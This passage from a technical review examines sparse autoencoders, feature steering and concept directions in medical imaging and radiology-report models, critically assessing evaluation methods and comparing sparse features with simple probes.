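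The researchers judged this consistency by eye. A specialist with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 of the roughly 2,900 strongly active features. The paper reports that these features captured various meaningful properties of cells, but it doesn't report how many of the 50 did. The autoencoder had not been trained on the other collections, but DinoBloom may have been. The PLUTO study's test on CPTAC slides has the same limitation.

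A stricter test used blood samples from 189 people, who were either healthy or had one of four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia. For each person, Dasdelen and colleagues counted how often each feature was active across the cells, then trained a logistic regression on the counts. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.83, about the same as a published deep-learning model. It correctly identified every healthy donor but only 55% of the patients with one subtype.

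Specialists also examined the features that differed most between two subtypes. They recognised 32 of the top 50 features for one subtype as specific to it, but only 10 of the top 50 for the other. The unrecognised features might reflect real differences that specialists don't use, or differences between a few patients' samples.

Dasdelen and colleagues did not train the same classifier on DinoBloom's original embeddings, so their study can't show whether sparse features generalise better than those embeddings. Witte and colleagues made that comparison when predicting prostate cancer relapse. The full set of sparse features helped slightly on the two training scanners but not, on average, in unseen conditions, and these results were as mixed as those on photographs.

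### Editing features in X-ray and mammogram models

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case of steering in a medical model in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. Their autoencoder, SAE-Rad, finds 49,152 features in RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder. They changed one feature's value, rebuilt the embedding, and gave it to an image generator trained to generate X-rays from RAD-DINO embeddings. Raising a pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the image, and lowering the feature removed it. A feature for an enlarged heart behaved the same way. The published test covers only these two features, which both represent large, obvious findings.

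Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, measured how keeping or deleting autoencoder features changes a classifier's AUC. The autoencoder has 16,384 features and is applied to the last layer of Mammo-CLIP, a mammography model. Nakka ranked the features by their average activation on images with and without a finding, then either kept only the top few or deleted them. Keeping as few as ten nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, and deleting more than ten lowered it sharply.

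This shows that the classifiers rely on a small number of features, but not that those features represent the finding. Ranking by average activation favours features that are active on every mammogram. One of the top features, number 15699, responds to the background and is active whether or not there are calcifications. Deleting the most active features may also damage the embedding as a whole, so a fair control would delete equally active features unrelated to the finding.

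Nakka also tested whether the features point to the lesions that radiologists outlined. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top ten features in the fine-tuned classifiers averaged 0.17 for masses and 0.11 for calcifications. No feature exceeded 0.09 in the model before fine-tuning. Nakka describes the calcification features as better aligned than the mass features, although their average is lower. The calcification scores may be low because the method always marks the 5% of positions with the highest values, an area much larger than a small cluster of calcifications.

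### Steering a model that writes reports

The largest test of steering had much worse results. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of its language model. GPT-4o described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The clear ones included features for chest tubes, for a calcified or twisted aorta, and for the word "however".

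The researchers then steered MAIRA-2 with features that had scored well, adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to every token while it wrote reports for 7,906 studies. A language model compared these reports with the originals. The most precise feature for steering produced only the intended change in 11.3% of reports. A feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) produced the intended change along with others in 27.4%. Averaged over all features, about 35% of reports did not change.

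Steering with several features altered more than half of the reports but had almost none of the intended effect. For example, GPT-4o had described one feature as immediate notification of findings by telephone. Steering with it added a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) and a second effusion to the report, but no mention of a telephone call.

Some failures may come from the test, since adding pleural effusion to a report that already describes effusions on both sides should change nothing. Bouzid and colleagues also suggest that the features may still mix several concepts, or that MAIRA-2 may represent some concepts non-linearly. The results don't show that medical models are harder to steer than general ones, because Pach and colleagues changed the vision encoder and asked for one word, while Bouzid and colleagues changed the language model and judged a whole report. According to Bouzid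 and colleagues, studies of general language models also found many failures and measured side effects less thoroughly.

The dictionary may also capture little about images. MAIRA-2 turns each X-ray into 1,369 tokens, and the researchers kept only the last one for training the autoencoder. Most of the training tokens were text, so many features probably concern how radiologists write.

### Concept directions without an autoencoder

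With labelled cases, researchers can find a direction for a concept without a dictionary. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, did this for a radiology model from the company Harrison.ai. For each finding, they took the average activation over cases with the finding, μ₊, and over cases without it, μ₋, and used the difference, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

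A new case's position along this direction predicted the finding with an average AUC of 0.87 for 17 chest findings and 0.90 for 24 bone and joint findings. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added or subtracted *d* inside the model on cases without the finding and recorded how the score for the first token of the finding's name changed. The table shows the results for five of the chest findings.

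| Finding | Subtracting *d* | Adding *d* | Adding 2*d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Enlarged heart | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Pleural effusion | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |

Adding a finding's direction raised the score for eight of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 bone and joint findings. Subtracting it lowered the score for every finding, so Mall and colleagues consider the remaining directions dependable for suppression.

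That conclusion is too strong, because adding the direction also lowered the score at both strengths for 21 of the 41 findings. For pleural effusion, adding it lowered the score more than subtracting it did. The researchers scaled the added vector to be as long as the model's average activation, and adding a vector of that length in any direction might make a particular word less likely. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the suppression is specific to the finding. A general disturbance is a less likely explanation for the 19 findings where adding the direction raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. Even for these, the test covers only the first token of the finding's name, which "joint effusion", "joint replacement" and "joint space narrowing" probably share.

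### What changes when the images are medical

Labelling features is harder in medical images because it requires medical knowledge. Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted that it could read X-rays, so it could not correctly label features for things that are visible in the images but rarely mentioned in reports. Abdulaal and colleagues also derived their labels from reports. MedGemma can process images, but Renzulli and colleagues used it both to name the features and to test the names, so the same misreading could affect both steps.

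*MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan et al., 2026) trains autoencoders on Merlin, a vision-language model for abdominal CT, and labels each feature with the medical term whose text embedding is closest to the feature's decoder vector. To check the labels, MedGemma reads the patient's report for each scan and classifies the terms of the most active features as aligned if the report supports them, unaligned if it contradicts or does not support them, and uncertain if it is unclear. The score for each class is the fraction of these terms that fall in it.

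These are typical scores for one collection, where the median aligned score was between 0.30 and 0.35. On a second collection, the median aligned score was below 0.1 and the unaligned score was above 0.8. Haque and colleagues think that differences in reporting style explain part of the gap between the collections, so the features aren't necessarily worse on the second. Radiologists often leave out normal and minor findings, and a correct label counts as an error if the report doesn't mention it. The aligned scores could also be too high, because "liver" fits almost any abdominal report. Scoring each scan against another patient's report would show how much of the agreement is specific to the patient. The labels also depend on how well Merlin matches images to words, and CLIP-Dissect had the same weakness on mammograms.

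Errors in medical findings are also harder for lay readers to notice. Anyone can see that a love poem has become a poem about pencils, and Pach and colleagues could recruit 71 people online to judge photographs. An invented pneumothorax reads as smoothly as a real one, so only someone who can interpret the X-ray will catch it. Expert checks therefore tend to be small, with one specialist reviewing the blood-cell features and one radiologist reviewing SAE-Rad's reports.

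Rare findings provide few examples for testing a feature's description. Bouzid and colleagues tested each description on up to 100 examples from the top fifth of a feature's activations, so a feature had to be active on about 500 of their 500,000 sampled tokens to provide all 100. They also found that features active more often were easier to steer with (correlation 0.40), and they suspect that the model learned these features better. If so, steering will work worst for the rare diseases that a radiologist is most likely to want help with.

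Features are less distinct for findings that occur together. Eight of the 21 feature names from *MedSAE* include pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), and several of those also include an enlarged heart, which often accompanies oedema. In Harrison.Rad, the directions for central venous catheters and breathing tubes have a cosine similarity of 0.75, although the catheter is a thin line into a vein and the breathing tube sits in the windpipe. Mall and colleagues interpret such clusters as a sign that the model groups findings as a radiologist would.

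Co-occurrence alone could produce a similarity that high. Suppose a model represents catheters and tubes as two directions at right angles, *c* and *t*, each of length 1. Suppose 60% of patients with a catheter also have a tube, compared with 10% of those without, and the same holds the other way round. Subtracting the average for patients without a device from the average for patients with it then gives *c* + 0.5*t* for catheters and *t* + 0.5*c* for tubes. Their cosine similarity is 1/1.25, or 0.8, although the model represents the two concepts separately. Comparing patients who have both devices with patients who have only one would remove the effect. Everyday photographs also contain correlated objects, but a photograph of a keyboard without a mouse is much easier to find than a large set of intensive-care patients with only one of these devices.

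### Do simple probes work as well?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features, even if imperfect, are useful for classification. They used language models and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best classifier from five ordinary methods, then chose again with classifiers trained on sparse features added to the options. The sparse-feature classifiers won on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly when they were included.

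Kantamneni and colleagues had expected sparse features to help when data are poor, but found no average improvement with training sets as small as two examples, classes as rare as 5%, or wrong labels in up to half of the examples. On eight tasks with shifted test data, such as text in another language, ordinary logistic regression generalised better. Medical datasets often have few examples, rare classes and data from new hospitals, so these results are a serious reason to doubt that sparse features will help there, although they come from text. The researchers don't rule out other uses for sparse autoencoders.

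Most of the medical studies didn't make this comparison. SAE-Rad is the most ambitious attempt to use sparse features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature based on the reports for the X-rays that activate it most. For a new X-ray, it combined the descriptions of the active features into a report. The table compares SAE-Rad's scores with those of other systems. Higher scores are better, and BLEU-4 measures only overlap in wording.

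| System | Factual agreement (RadFact) | 14 labels (macro-F1) | Wording (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the report of the most similar X-ray | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

SAE-Rad identifies findings much better than CheXagent, a general-purpose chest X-ray model, without training the language model. In the radiologist's review of 30 reports from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying method, SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits and had about half the rate of clinically significant errors. But these comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the sparse features, because the copying method uses one old report, whereas SAE-Rad draws on many reports and a strong language model. A fairer test would give Claude the reports of the 15 most similar X-rays, or the outputs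 of linear probes for the 14 labels.

In medical studies that compared sparse features with the original embedding, the embedding usually performed at least as well. Nakka reconstructed Mammo-CLIP's features with the autoencoder before classification, which lowered the AUC for masses from 0.786 to 0.763 in the pretrained model and from 0.856 to 0.855 in the fine-tuned one. However, Nakka trained the classifiers on the original features, which puts the reconstructed ones at a disadvantage. Small sets of sparse features also performed worse than the full embedding in the CT and MRI study by Wesp and colleagues and, for most cell types, in BioScore. The main exception is the mixed result on prostate cancer relapse.

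The same question applies to steering. Bouzid and colleagues cite a benchmark on general language models in which almost all steering methods did far worse than prompting or fine-tuning. Steering one feature in MAIRA-2 makes it omit comparisons with earlier X-rays, and an obvious baseline would be to prompt the model to do the same. Another test would be to compare steering with sparse features to steering with simple differences between average activations in the same medical model.

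Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for medical models because they can reveal unexpected concepts, such as Mammo-CLIP's background feature. A probe, by contrast, needs labels for a concept that someone has already thought of. The case for using sparse autoencoders to explore what a model has learned is stronger than the case for using them to improve its predictions.

### Following one feature into another model

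A dictionary trained on one model can work on a second if the second is a further-trained version of the first. Nakka trained a single autoencoder on a classifier for suspicious calcifications and reused it for the pretrained Mammo-CLIP and for classifiers of masses, which made it possible to follow individual features across models. Feature 13867 became the main signal for calcifications after fine-tuning, while the background feature was active both before and after. However, the pretrained model's low lesion scores may partly reflect the use of a dictionary made for a different version.

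*PSF-Med* (2026) applies a ready-made autoencoder for Google's general-purpose Gemma language models to a medical model, MedGemma, to study why it changes its answer when someone rewords a question. The autoencoder leaves only 0.54% of the variation in MedGemma's activations unexplained, with about 77 active features per token. An autoencoder for a general model can therefore describe the language side of a medical model almost completely.

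Good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature has kept its meaning, since autoencoders in the CT and MRI study also reconstructed an untrained network's embeddings well. A feature that responds to "opacity" in political essays in Gemma might respond to shadows on the lung in MedGemma. Labelling the same features separately in each model would show how often their meanings change. The same check would work for a DINOv3 dictionary applied to MedDINOv3.
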